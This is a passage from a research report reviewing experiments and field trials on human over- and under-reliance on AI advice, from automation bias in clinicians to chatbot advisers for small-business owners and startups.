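People in the medical chatbot experiment failed to use many of the correct suggestions the models gave them. In other laboratory experiments, people have mostly made the opposite mistake of following advice they should have rejected.

### Two errors from the cockpit

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, traces research on automation bias back to aviation. In the late 1990s, the psychologists Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flight task. Some had a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. These students did worse at monitoring than those who had to watch the instruments themselves.

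The students with the computer made two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong prompt, as some students did even when their training and other instruments contradicted the computer. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the aid did not flag it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* applies both terms to clinicians who use AI.

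The café owner would commit the first error by borrowing on the plan's repayment schedule. She would commit the second, omission, by failing to look for her guarantee because the plan contains no warning about it. Omission matters more for unknown unknowns. The cockpit computer was meant to raise alarms, so the absence of one carried some information. A chatbot that writes a fundraising plan is not meant to do this, but the owner may still take the absence of a warning to mean that nothing is wrong.

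How much the adviser's silence should reassure her depends on its recall, the share of real problems it catches. Suppose 40 out of 100 owners in her position have a serious hidden problem, and the adviser never raises a false alarm. If it catches 90% of the problems, it gives no warning to 64 owners, only four of whom have a problem. An owner who gets no warning then has about a 6% chance of a hidden problem, down from 40%. If it catches 36%, which was Claude Opus 4.7's DLawBench score on the questions a lawyer would ask, the chance falls only to about 30%.

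Experiments with LLMs have mostly measured errors of commission, because researchers can easily plant a wrong answer and count how many people repeat it. To measure errors of omission, where people miss something the AI didn't mention, researchers need to know what people would have found on their own.

### When a pair beats its better half

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the pairs did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. For example, if a person is right 60% of the time and an AI system 80%, a pair that is right 75% of the time does better than the person but worse than the AI system.

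The pairs tended to gain when people were better than the AI at the task, and to lose when the AI was better. A plausible reason is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the advice is bad. Losses were concentrated in tasks where people made a decision, while tasks where they created something, such as a text, looked more promising. The experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023, so many used older AI that made predictions but couldn't hold a conversation. But Csaszar and colleagues got a similar result with newer models in the Kickstarter contest, where the human-AI teams they formed by calculation did not beat the best model.

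For a founder with no other adviser, the relevant comparison is with people alone, and it is encouraging. But a single business decision mixes both kinds of task. The café owner probably knows more than the chatbot about who buys lunch on her street and less about bank guarantees, and she has to recognise which kind of task she is facing.

### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own intuition and reasoning. They distinguish it from offloading, where a person hands over one step, such as a sum, and keeps thinking about the rest.

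Their three experiments used seven puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people first think it costs 10.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o within the survey. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, always with a short explanation. People working alone solved 46% of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71% when it was right and 32% when it was wrong. People with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for people working alone, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

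In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. In the third, some of the 450 participants received a bonus for each correct answer and were told after each puzzle whether they were right. The table covers only puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot, which they did a little over half the time in the first two experiments.

| Condition | Rejected right advice (under-reliance) | Followed wrong advice (over-reliance) |
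|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 7% | 80% |
| Second, no time limit | 20% | 75% |
| Second, 30 seconds | 33% | 72% |
| Third, no bonus or feedback | 12% | 80% |
| Third, bonus and feedback | 8% | 58% |

Over-reliance was far more common than under-reliance in every condition. But the last column exaggerates the harm, because many people would have reached the chatbot's wrong answer on their own. The change in accuracy is a better measure of the harm. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points across all puzzles in the first experiment. If the chatbot affected only the people who consulted it, wrong advice lowered the accuracy of answers they gave with its help by about 27 percentage points, and right advice raised it by about 46.

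By the same figures, access to the chatbot would raise the average score as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time, so surrendering to it can be a reasonable policy. Shaw told PsyPost that using AI is not irrational and that what matters is knowing when it helps. But an average score counts every puzzle equally, while some of a founder's decisions matter more than others. One bad loan can cost the café owner more than a hundred good flyers bring in.

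Bonuses and feedback reduced both errors, so people got better at telling right advice from wrong rather than just becoming more suspicious. They still followed wrong advice more than half the time. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong advice in the first experiment, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

### Giving up "I don't know"

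Shaw and Nave did not measure whether people declined to answer. Declining is an important choice for a founder, since the café owner would go to a solicitor on realising that they didn't know what they had signed.

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people to measure how far people follow AI advice. Participants answered six questions about small details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong, so that following its advice could not be mistaken for sensible delegation.

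In the first experiment, people who could consult AI declined to answer 6% of the questions, against 36% for people without it. In a repeat, the figures were 3% and 44%. In the experiments with no money at stake, people with AI answered correctly about a third as often as people without it (9% against 28%). In the one experiment that measured confidence, people with AI rated theirs at 76 out of 100, against 30 for those without it. The effect was just as large when the advice appeared automatically, as it does above many search results.

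In three of the experiments, some participants also earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and kept the same pay if they declined to answer. When they were reminded of these terms before every question, people with AI consulted it on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. They declined 8% of the questions instead of 2%, while people without AI declined 41%. These rates imply that people without AI lost about half a cent per question and people with it lost about six cents. Most of them would have earned more by declining every question.

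Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the advice is usually right. Newer models got many of the film questions right. People also rarely need an answer to a film trivia question, and participants lost nothing by guessing when no money was at stake. But the results with money are harder to dismiss, because guessing could then cost participants money.

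These findings are surprising given older research on advice from other people. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that people typically give such advice too little weight, moving about a third of the way towards the adviser's view when moving halfway would make them more accurate.

### Doctors with right and wrong advice

Most participants in puzzle and trivia experiments are amateurs at the task. Doctors can use years of training to judge a chatbot's answer, but experiments have found that they sometimes follow wrong advice and sometimes reject correct advice.

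*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All of them had completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do and how to evaluate their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with ChatGPT-4o recommendations they were free to ignore. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

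Doctors with error-free advice scored 85% on diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points overall and 18 points for the single most likely diagnosis. The flawed advice had planted errors in only three of the six cases, so if the two groups did equally well on the other three, the gap on the cases with errors was about twice as large as the average across all six. But no group worked without AI, so the trial can't show whether doctors with flawed advice did worse than they would have alone.

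*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions on mammograms that supposedly came from a new AI product. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Experience therefore gave partial protection. A founder who has run a café for ten years has that kind of experience with menus and staff, but probably not with loan agreements.

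Doctors also fail to use good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well on its own. The doctors either didn't get the right answer out of the model or didn't accept it. A later trial of patient care found a modest improvement. Because doctors can follow planted errors in one trial and gain little from good advice in another, no single figure describes how much people rely on AI.

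Behaviour in real clinics may differ again. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which researchers could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. The doctors evidently did not copy the chatbot's output wholesale, but it is unclear from the notes whether they weighed it carefully or hardly read it.

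### Longer answers and trust

Chatbots tend to explain their answers at length, and length alone can make people trust an answer more. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues showed people LLMs' answers with explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Longer explanations raised people's confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. The café owner may therefore trust a 12-page fundraising plan more than a two-page one with the same mistake.

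Explanations can help if they give the reader something to check. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, radiologists did best when GPT-4 explained its reasoning step by step, rather than giving only a diagnosis or a list of five possibilities. They had the patient's details and images and could check each step against them. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. It also reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check.

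An explanation such as "This schedule assumes that the first café keeps its premises until the loan is repaid" would be useful to the café owner, because she could check it against her lease. Two paragraphs on why bank loans suit growing cafés would make the plan longer without giving her anything to check.

### Consultants and executives

The first well-known experiment on AI and business judgement was the Boston Consulting Group's 2023 test of GPT-4. According to Fortune (2023), the model improved creative work, but people who used it to solve a business problem did 23% worse than those who worked without it. Participants who had received half an hour of training on writing prompts and the model's limitations did even worse, which McGlauflin (2023) attributes to overconfidence. GPT-4 is long out of date, and a current model might well solve the problem. The training result is more worrying,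 since a founder could easily take a similar short course. The doctors in Pakistan had 40 times as much training, and planted errors still misled many of them.

Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) showed nearly 300 managers and executives a chart of the recent share price of the chip maker Nvidia and asked them to forecast the price a month ahead. Participants then either consulted ChatGPT or discussed the question with colleagues, and forecast again (Çelebi, 2025, *AI made executives worse at stock picking*). Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and more confident, and their forecasts got worse, while those who talked to colleagues became more cautious and their forecasts improved. In their Harvard Business Review article, *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (2025), the researchers suggest that ChatGPT's authoritative voice and detailed answers made people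 feel assured.

The accuracy result is weaker than it sounds because all the executives forecast the same share over the same month. Their errors were therefore not independent, and the optimists could have been more accurate in a different month. The change in confidence doesn't depend on how the share price moved. It suggests that a founder who consults a chatbot instead of other business owners may lose some useful doubt, even if the chatbot knows more than the owners do.

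### More factors, the same foresight

*AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints* (Kanis, Mann and Stumpf-Wollersheim, 2026) tested whether AI makes people consider things they would otherwise have missed, which neither of the experiments above did. It is the closest laboratory test of this report's main question.

The 348 participants had all held jobs with responsibility for business strategy, and about 70% were currently managers or top-level employees. They watched the Kickstarter pitch videos of two startups. Vitaloop, which made a portable water-filter bottle, had raised its money, delivered on time and gone on to sell through ordinary retailers. Tidee, which made a charging and storage unit for power sockets, had done none of these. After each video, participants listed pros and cons as an investor would and weighted each from 0 to 7. They then chose the startup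 they expected to do better and rated each startup's chance of success.

The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four groups, with or without a chatbot and with or without a time limit. People with a time limit had three minutes for each startup, including the video, and 20 seconds for the choice. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o and had a transcript of each pitch. The researchers instructed it to use no other facts about the startup. They also told it to list ten pros and ten cons when somebody asked for them, labelled with categories such as market size, costs and funding.

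Breadth is the number of categories a person's points covered, counted separately for the two startups, so the maximum was 20. Depth is the average number of points per category. The last three rows come from a questionnaire, and higher scores mean a stronger feeling.

| | No AI, no limit | AI, no limit | No AI, time limit | AI, time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 87 | 85 | 105 | 71 |
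| Breadth | 4.10 | 9.42 | 3.23 | 4.15 |
| Depth | 2.39 | 1.59 | 2.43 | 1.48 |
| Share of points about costs, competition, funding and similar matters | 17% | 42% | 13% | 30% |
| Chose the successful startup | 62% | 66% | 54% | 65% |
| Information overload | 1.59 | 2.36 | 2.36 | 3.46 |
| Ownership of the lists and decision | 5.59 | 4.96 | 5.16 | 4.45 |
| Time pressure | 2.05 | 2.61 | 4.26 | 5.56 |

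With AI, people considered more categories in less detail, felt more overloaded, and felt less attached to their own lists and decision. These differences were statistically significant with and without the time limit, but AI made no statistically significant difference to how many people chose the successful startup. People with AI remembered fewer of the points they had thought of themselves.

The gain in breadth is partly built into the design, because the chatbot listed points under the same ten categories that the researchers used to measure breadth. A participant who pasted in its list would score very well without thinking about any of it. The fourth row is better evidence that an LLM can widen the range of what managers write about. People working without the chatbot wrote mostly about the product and its customers, and the chatbot more than doubled the share of points about matters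 such as costs and competitors.

The experiment found no significant effect of AI on foresight, but it can't exclude a fairly large benefit. Under the time limit, AI users were 10.5 percentage points more likely to choose the right startup. Given the group sizes, a rough 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 25. Without the limit, it runs from a loss of about 10 points to a gain of 18. When Kanis and colleagues repeated the test with a different pair of startups, a milk frother and an electric wagon, AI significantly improved foresight under time pressure.

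However, the researchers excluded 37% of the people in the group with both AI and a time limit, far more than in most other groups, for reasons such as not using the chatbot or not completing the task properly. If those people coped worst, the results for the remaining 71 make AI look better than it was. With everybody included, the gap under the time limit shrinks to about 7 points.

One chatbot answer printed in the paper suggests why a longer list might not help. It gives ten pros and ten cons for Tidee, the startup that failed, and weights each between 4 and 7. The pros total 57 and the cons 56, so a reader who trusted the weights would learn almost nothing about whether to invest. Like the 20 warnings in the café example, such a list has low precision.

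The experiment also had no hidden fact for the chatbot to help uncover. Participants and chatbot had the same pitch, and the task was to forecast a stranger's success. If a heading such as "funding" reminded the café owner of her guarantee, it could save her house without improving her forecast of café sales. Kanis and colleagues tested better forecasting as a possible benefit of considering more factors, but a founder might gain more from remembering a fact she had overlooked.

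### What carries over to founders

A founder has far more at stake than a participant playing for 10 cents. Money made people more careful in these experiments, and Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in 2000 that people made fewer automation errors when they were accountable for accuracy. The café owner will probably read a plan for £80,000 more critically than Shaw and Nave's participants read an answer to a puzzle. But care helps only if she can check the advice, and she may not understand her guarantee even after reading it twice, while a participant can redo the bat-and-ball arithmetic in a minute.

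The founder also chooses her own question, whereas laboratory participants all get the same sensible one. If she followed sound advice on the wrong question, none of these experiments would count that as an error. She wants to open the second café, while participants working out the price of a ball have no reason to prefer a particular answer.

The lack of feedback on strategic decisions may matter most. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, over-reliance fell most when people were offered a bonus and also learned after every puzzle whether they were right. Founders have money at stake but don't get that feedback on strategic decisions. They do get quick feedback on small tasks, which chatbots often do well, and this could increase their over-reliance. In the mammogram experiment, the first ten suggestions were always correct, to establish the system's credibility before the errors began. An owner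 who has had a year of good flyers and polite emails from a chatbot has had a similar experience by the time she asks it about a loan.

Several researchers have tried making people think before they see the advice, which might help with errors of commission. Even the basic measurement of errors of omission is missing. To make that measurement, an experimenter could give founders a folder of a firm's papers, including a lease with a dangerous clause, give half of them a chatbot's plan that doesn't mention the clause, and count how many in each group open the lease.

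## Field experiments: what happened to firms whose owners had AI advice

In a field experiment, researchers give AI to people who run real firms, let them use it as they like, and measure what the firms earn. In a trial in Kenya, half of a group of small-business owners got an AI adviser. In a later trial with startups, every founder got AI tools, but only half were shown how other firms had reorganised their work around AI.

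### An adviser on WhatsApp

The Kenyan trial ran from May to November 2023. Otis, Clarke and colleagues recruited 640 owners through Facebook advertisements (*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, 2024). The typical owner was 26 years old, had a college degree and had been in business for a year. Some sold food or clothes, while others kept chickens or ran cybershops, which sell internet access and printing. Monthly profits ranged from about $15 near the bottom of the group to about $340 near the top.

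The researchers chose 322 owners at random and gave them free, unlimited use of an adviser built on GPT-4 through WhatsApp. The other 318 got links to standard business guides from the International Labour Organization, which served as a placebo. Both groups got something meant to help and regular reminders to use it, so attention alone should not explain any difference between them. Only one of the 640 owners mentioned the guides when later describing changes to the business.

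Otis and colleagues gave the adviser standing instructions, which are in the published paper's online appendix. It was to act as a mentor to Kenyan entrepreneurs with limited resources, avoid costly solutions, and learn about the business before offering three to five practical strategies. Owners could type a number to hear more about any of them. Owners also got more preparation than most founders have when they start using a chatbot. A short introduction warned them that the advice might be wrong, encouraged them to think carefully about what to follow, and suggested, as an example, that a farmer who wanted to earn more should mention the crop, the size of the plot and the drought.

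In one conversation the researchers reproduce, the owner of a fast-food joint next to a minibus terminus asked how to get ahead of nearby rivals. The adviser made five suggestions that could apply to almost any food stall: distinctive dishes, better service, a loyalty scheme, community events and cleanliness. It did not ask about prices, costs or regular customers, despite instructions to learn about the business first.

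### The average and the two halves

Over the next two months, the researchers surveyed the owners four times about their weekly and monthly revenue and profit. They combined the answers into one index, measured in standard deviations. They had announced in advance that they would compare owners whose firms started above the median on this index with those whose firms started below it. The table gives their 2024 estimates.

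| Owners | Effect of having the adviser (s.d.) | 95% interval | Rough change in profit or revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 640 | 0.05 | −0.06 to 0.16 | up 3–4% |
| Weaker half at the start | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 | down 8–10% |
| Stronger half at the start | 0.19 | −0.02 to 0.38 | up about 15% |
| Gap between the halves | 0.27 | 0.06 to 0.48 | |

The average effect is close to zero, and it fell to −0.01 when the researchers limited the influence of the largest values more strictly. But the interval is wide, running from a loss of about 5% to a gain of more than 10% if 0.05 standard deviations is worth 3–4%. A review the researchers cite found that in-person business training raises profits by about 10% on average. The trial therefore can't rule out that the adviser was, on average, about as good as a human-led course, while costing a few dollars per owner instead of hundreds.

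The evidence that the adviser hurt weaker owners is better than the evidence that it helped stronger ones. The confidence interval for the stronger half includes zero (p = 0.07). Otis and colleagues also corrected for testing several effects at once, because testing more effects makes it more likely that one will look significant by chance. After the correction, the p-value was 0.02 for the weaker owners' loss, 0.02 for the gap between the halves, and 0.09 for the stronger owners' gain.

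Summaries of the trial differ in how they treat that uncertainty. The abstract of the Management Science version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, puts the weaker owners' loss at nearly 10% and says that stronger owners "may have benefited" by over 15%. An overview of the researchers' article for MIT Sloan Management Review states the stronger owners' gain without the "may".

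The gap between stronger and weaker owners held up in most of the researchers' checks. It was weakest when they put revenue and profit on a scale similar to a logarithm, which they argue is wrong for these data because it exaggerates differences between firms that earn almost nothing. They also used a machine-learning method to sort owners by predicted gain. The half with lower predicted gains lost 0.27 standard deviations, while the other half gained 0.35 and included many more of the stronger owners.

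All these figures measure the effect of having access to the adviser, so they include the 47 owners who never sent it a message. The owners reported the figures themselves. Two months is also a short time to judge a business decision. If an owner paid for advertising in September that brought in customers in December, the trial counted the cost of the advertising but not the sales it produced.

### Similar advice, different choices

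Earlier workplace experiments, in which people used AI for a set task such as answering customers, had mostly found that the weakest workers gained the most. The Kenyan owners had no set task and decided what to ask about and which suggestions to act on. To find the cause of the uneven results, Otis and colleagues examined the owners' messages, the adviser's replies and the owners' descriptions of what they had changed.

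The two halves used the adviser in much the same way. About 88% of the weaker owners and 84% of the stronger ones sent it at least one message, with a median of about nine messages in each group. Their questions were about equally long and covered similar topics. The average owner got just under 24 suggestions. The researchers also trained software to predict from the questions which half an owner was in. It was right 49% of the time, slightly worse than always guessing the larger group, and it did no better with the adviser's replies.

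Owners in both halves seem to have acted on some of the advice. When a word appeared in the adviser's replies to an owner, it was 2.8 percentage points more likely to appear in that owner's later account of changes to the business, from a baseline of about 0.2%. The comparison controls for whether the owner had already used the word in a question. The adviser had no information about owners beyond their messages, so the researchers treat the remaining link as the effect of the advice.

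Weaker and stronger owners made different kinds of changes. Among weaker owners without the adviser, 39% mentioned discounts or advertising, and having the adviser raised that by 11.8 points. (The published appendix has 41% and 11.9 points.) Stronger owners with the adviser used about 20% more unusual words, such as "detergent" and "headphones", than stronger owners without it, which suggests that their changes were specific to their trade. One had learned about other sources of power for blackouts, and another had started renting out gaming accessories in a cybershop. A poultry farmer bought the better chicks that the adviser had recommended and could then sell chicks for 250 to 300 shillings each, up from 150.

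Stronger owners were also about ten percentage points more likely to mention the adviser when they described their changes, while the increase among weaker owners was too small to distinguish from zero. This is weak evidence that stronger owners used the adviser better, because an owner whose profits have just gone up has more reason to credit it.

Otis and colleagues conclude that the weaker owners chose generic advice that did not suit their firms, but figures in the online appendix complicate this. Without the adviser, 55% of stronger owners mentioned discounts or advertising, a much higher share than among weaker owners. With the adviser, the shares were about 53% for weaker owners and 50% for stronger owners. The weaker owners had therefore become about as likely to discount or advertise as the stronger owners already were, so doing these things cannot by itself explain their losses.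 If discounts and advertising explain the losses, they must have suited the weaker firms less well, or the weaker owners must have carried them out badly. The researchers counted keywords, which do not show how deep a discount was or how much an advertisement cost.

### Two owners with the same list

An invented example shows how the same suggestions can help one firm and harm another. A lunch stall and a cybershop each make 50 sales a day at 200 shillings. The stall spends 140 shillings on ingredients for each meal, so it earns 60 per sale, or 3,000 a day before rent. The cybershop spends 20 shillings on electricity for each hour at a computer, so it earns 180 per sale, or 9,000 a day. An AI adviser sends both owners the same three suggestions.

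| Suggestion | Change in the stall's daily earnings | Change in the cybershop's daily earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Cut prices by 10% | −800 | +1,400 |
| Hire a battery for power cuts | −300 | +1,500 |
| Sell tea | +600 | −200 |

After the price cut, the stall sells 55 meals and earns 40 shillings on each, or 2,200 in all. The cybershop had empty seats, so its sales rise to 65 and it earns 160 on each, or 10,400 in all. The stall cooks with charcoal, so the battery is wasted there. People queuing at the stall will buy tea, but few of the cybershop's customers want it next to a keyboard.

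The price cut works so differently because of the margin, the part of the price left after the direct costs of a sale. If m is the margin and d the price cut, both as shares of the old price, sales have to rise by

d / (m − d)

just to keep earnings where they were. The stall's margin is 30%, so a 10% cut has to bring in 50% more customers. The cybershop's margin is 90%, so it needs only 12.5% more.

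If both owners cut their prices, the stall loses more than a quarter of its earnings, but a researcher who looked only at the owners' average gain of 300 shillings a day would think the advice mildly helpful. What an owner picks from the list also matters, because the stall's owner could have picked the tea instead.

Otis and colleagues sketch their own version of this argument, in which most suggestions make little difference, discounts lower earnings and renting out gaming accessories raises them. The invented example, where a suggestion's effect depends on the firm, fits the figures on discounts and advertising better than their sketch, which gives each suggestion the same effect on every firm.

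The stall's owner knows what the ingredients cost but may not know that this determines whether a discount can be profitable. The adviser could have asked, "What do the ingredients for one meal cost you?" Like the question about the café owner's guarantee, this one is hard to think of, even though the owner could easily answer it.

### The explanation that changed

In the paper's first public draft, from February 2024, Otis and colleagues reported nearly the same estimates for revenue and profit but explained them differently. They wrote in the abstract that weaker owners did worse "because they sought help on more challenging business tasks".

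The researchers measured how challenging each question was by converting it into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings. They then compared it with two benchmark questions, one from a business in desperate trouble and one from a business with few problems. One owner near the hard end had a shoe shop that was going bankrupt for lack of demand, while an owner at the easy end had 20,000 shillings to spend on expanding. Advice could plausibly help the second owner more.

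On this scale, the stronger owners' questions were 0.22 standard deviations easier, but the 95% interval ran from 0.47 easier to 0.04 harder (p = 0.10). Other versions of the comparison gave p-values between 0.03 and 0.05. These results only weakly support the causal explanation in the abstract. A later 2024 version reported no meaningful difference in what the stronger and weaker halves asked and attributed the result to which suggestions they chose, an explanation the published abstract keeps.

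The profit estimates barely moved between versions because the researchers had chosen that comparison before they saw the results. They looked for the explanation afterwards, in thousands of messages and suggestions. There are so many ways to compare that much text that some comparisons will show a difference by chance. The researchers had also chosen seven measures of possible causes in advance, such as management practices, use of time and use of technology. None showed a clear effect once they corrected for the number of tests.

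Both explanations may be partly right. An owner close to bankruptcy is less likely to survive a discount that fails. The later test also doesn't rule out a modest difference in the questions, since the software's true accuracy could have been anywhere from 42% to 58%. The researchers call their analysis of the text exploratory in both the draft and the later version.

The two explanations lead to different advice. If hard questions caused the losses, owners in serious trouble should take their problems somewhere other than a chatbot, but if poor choices caused them, owners need help choosing among the chatbot's suggestions. To learn which explanation is right, researchers would also have to randomise how owners choose, for example by giving all owners the adviser and only some, picked at random, help with choosing.

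The overview of the MIT Sloan Management Review article goes further, saying that weaker owners "lacked the judgment" to filter out bad advice. But the researchers sorted owners by their firms' earnings, which a bad location or a lack of money to buy stock can also keep down. In the 2024 paper, Otis and colleagues are more careful, writing that they do not know whether the weaker owners could learn to choose better or whether the losses reflect deeper differences in skill. Human advice may have the same flaw, since most studies of business training do not report results separately for weaker and stronger firms, according to the February draft.

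### A wider spread and few warnings

The trial also provides some evidence on whether AI advice makes firms more alike. By Felin's argument about venture capitalists, firms with AI advisers should produce fewer extreme results. In Kenya, results instead became more spread out among owners who got the adviser, relative to the other owners. The standard deviation of their monthly profit was 3% larger than the other owners' before the trial and 22% larger afterwards. For monthly revenue, the difference grew from 7% to 32%. Otis and colleagues published these figures as background and did not test whether chance could explain the change. A few unusually successful firms may account for much of it. Felin's argument also concerns rare, enormous successes, which are much larger than the success of a food stall.

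The trial offers less evidence about unknown unknowns. In the appendix's list of the adviser's 100 most common suggestions, Otis and colleagues counted "Community Engagement" 59 times, "Loyalty Program" 41 times, "Legal Requirements" 12 times and "Licenses and Permits" 9 times. The adviser may have given similar warnings under other names, but it was instructed to suggest ways to improve performance and profit, and such suggestions are unlikely to mention a problem like a lease clause. Less than 4% of the owners' questions were about managing risk.

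A warning that worked would also barely show up in the results. Suppose the adviser had prompted one owner in 50 to read a loan agreement, and this had saved them from a ruinous debt three years later. Those owners would have earned the same as before during the two months of surveys, or slightly less if they had paid a lawyer.

The gaming accessories and the backup power show that a chatbot can lead owners to useful changes they might not have made without it. Some of the strong owners' changes were probably opportunities they had not considered, but how many is unknown, because nobody asked the owners before the trial what they already had in mind.

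### Startups that saw how other firms did it

In *Mapping AI into Production*, Kim, Kim and Koning (2026) studied a different kind of gap in founders' knowledge. Koning also worked on the Kenyan trial. The 515 startups in the study had joined the AI Founder Sprint, an online programme run by the business school INSEAD in autumn 2025. Nielsen reports in *Redesigning Workflows for AI* that the typical team had four members and that every firm got weekly three-hour technical classes and about $25,000 in credits for AI services.

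The two groups attended different weekly one-hour workshops. The control group studied standard startup methods, such as describing the ideal customer and testing ideas cheaply. The other group studied firms that had rebuilt their work around AI, using diagrams of the steps before and after the change. One of these firms, FazeShift, handles the bills that companies send their customers. Clerks normally do this work in eight steps, copying figures between spreadsheets, accounting software and bank websites. FazeShift had AI do all eight steps and left people to handle the exceptions. In another case, a founder gave the same product description to several AI coding tools, so that users could compare three versions instead of waiting months for one.

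Founders who saw these cases reported 44% more uses of AI than the control group, an average of 8.8 against 6.1, with most of the increase in product development and strategy. They also completed 12% more tasks and were 11 percentage points (18%) more likely to win paying customers. Their revenue was 1.9 times that of the control group.

Both groups had the tools and the technical training, so these alone did not show founders all the places where AI could help. The examples showed them some of the others. A leading chatbot could probably have described FazeShift's approach to any founder who asked, but a founder who had never imagined handing over the whole chain had no reason to ask. For that founder, this use of AI was an unknown unknown, in this case an opportunity that people in another firm already knew about.

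The trial does not show that AI advisers reveal unknown unknowns. People chose and taught the cases, and every startup had AI, so the trial does not compare firms that have AI with firms that don't. Its public registration, *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2025), also describes workshop sessions that explicitly encouraged founders to apply AI across the firm. Some of the extra uses may have come from this encouragement rather than from the cases. A third group that got the encouragement without the cases would have separated the two effects.

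The nearest equivalent for the café owner might be an afternoon with other café owners who use AI. If one of them mentioned uploading a lease and asking the AI what could go wrong, she might do the same with her own.

### How much weight the revenue figure can bear

The abstract of *Mapping AI into Production* and the summary from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, both report the 1.9 figure without a margin of error. The margin matters a great deal because a few firms earn most of the revenue in any large group of young startups. The abstract reports the largest gains among the top tenth of firms by revenue.

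In an invented example, two groups have 250 startups each, and 240 firms in each group earn $1,000 apiece. The other ten earn $20,000 each in the first group and $60,000 each in the second, so total revenue is $440,000 in the first group and $840,000 in the second. The second group's revenue is 1.9 times the first's, although 96% of the firms in each group earn the same amount. If three or four of the second group's top firms had landed in the first group by chance, the ratio would have been very different. The rise in the share of firms with paying customers is less sensitive to a few top firms, because each firm counts once however much it sells.

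In the registration, Kim and colleagues named three primary outcomes: the number of AI uses, an index of progress, and whether the firm was still operating six months after the programme. Revenue was a secondary outcome. The paper came out in March 2026, before those six months were over, so it could not show whether the firms that reorganised around AI lasted longer.

The results also rely on what founders reported. The main data came from the firms' weekly progress reports, according to the paper as quoted in *The Mapping Problem*, a blog post about the study. Two people independently checked each reported use of AI and removed duplicates. But founders who have just spent an hour on other firms' uses of AI are more likely to notice and list their own. A reported sale to a paying customer is harder to inflate this way. Hyunjin Kim, one of the researchers, also founded and chairs the INSEAD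 lab that supported the startups.

The abstract also reports that demand for outside investment was 39.5% lower among founders who saw the cases. Nielsen takes this to mean that the firms grew without the capital that growth normally requires. According to the registration, though, the researchers measured demand for capital as the investment that founders expected to need, which may differ from what they raise. The planned outcomes also included no count of mistakes, so a firm that hands eight steps to AI could score higher on completed tasks even if it sent out more wrong bills.

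The two trials measured strength at different times, so they agree less than they seem to that AI helps the strong most. Kenya's stronger owners were those who had earned more before the trial, while the top tenth of startups were those with the most revenue at the end. Nielsen reports that startups already ahead at the start did not gain much more than the others, so the startup trial does not confirm that AI gives more help to founders who were already doing well.

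### Practice and planning tools in 2026

Researchers have also tried AI as a practice partner. *Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (November 2026) reports a trial of Vantage, a tool that students used to practise business skills. At the four sites with both a control group and marks, the 36 students who practised with the tool scored 67.6% on a final business plan, and the 16 who did not scored 60.5%. With so few students, the true difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 14 points. The trial measured the quality of written plans, not the results of firms. Unlike advice, practice can leave students with planning skills they can still use when the chatbot is wrong.

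*Towards Designing for Resilience* (2026) describes BizChat, a planning tool that researchers introduced through workshops at a small business centre. They presented these as sessions on planning for uncertainty, with AI as one aid among several, so that owners could accept or refuse it on their own terms. The evidence comes from usage logs and ten interviews, with no comparison group, so it can't show whether the tool improved anyone's business.

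BizChat addresses part of the Kenyan adviser's problem, because it doesn't depend entirely on what the owner thinks to type. It starts with guided questions and can take details from the firm's website. A café's website would show what the café sells and when it opens, but not when the landlord can end the lease.

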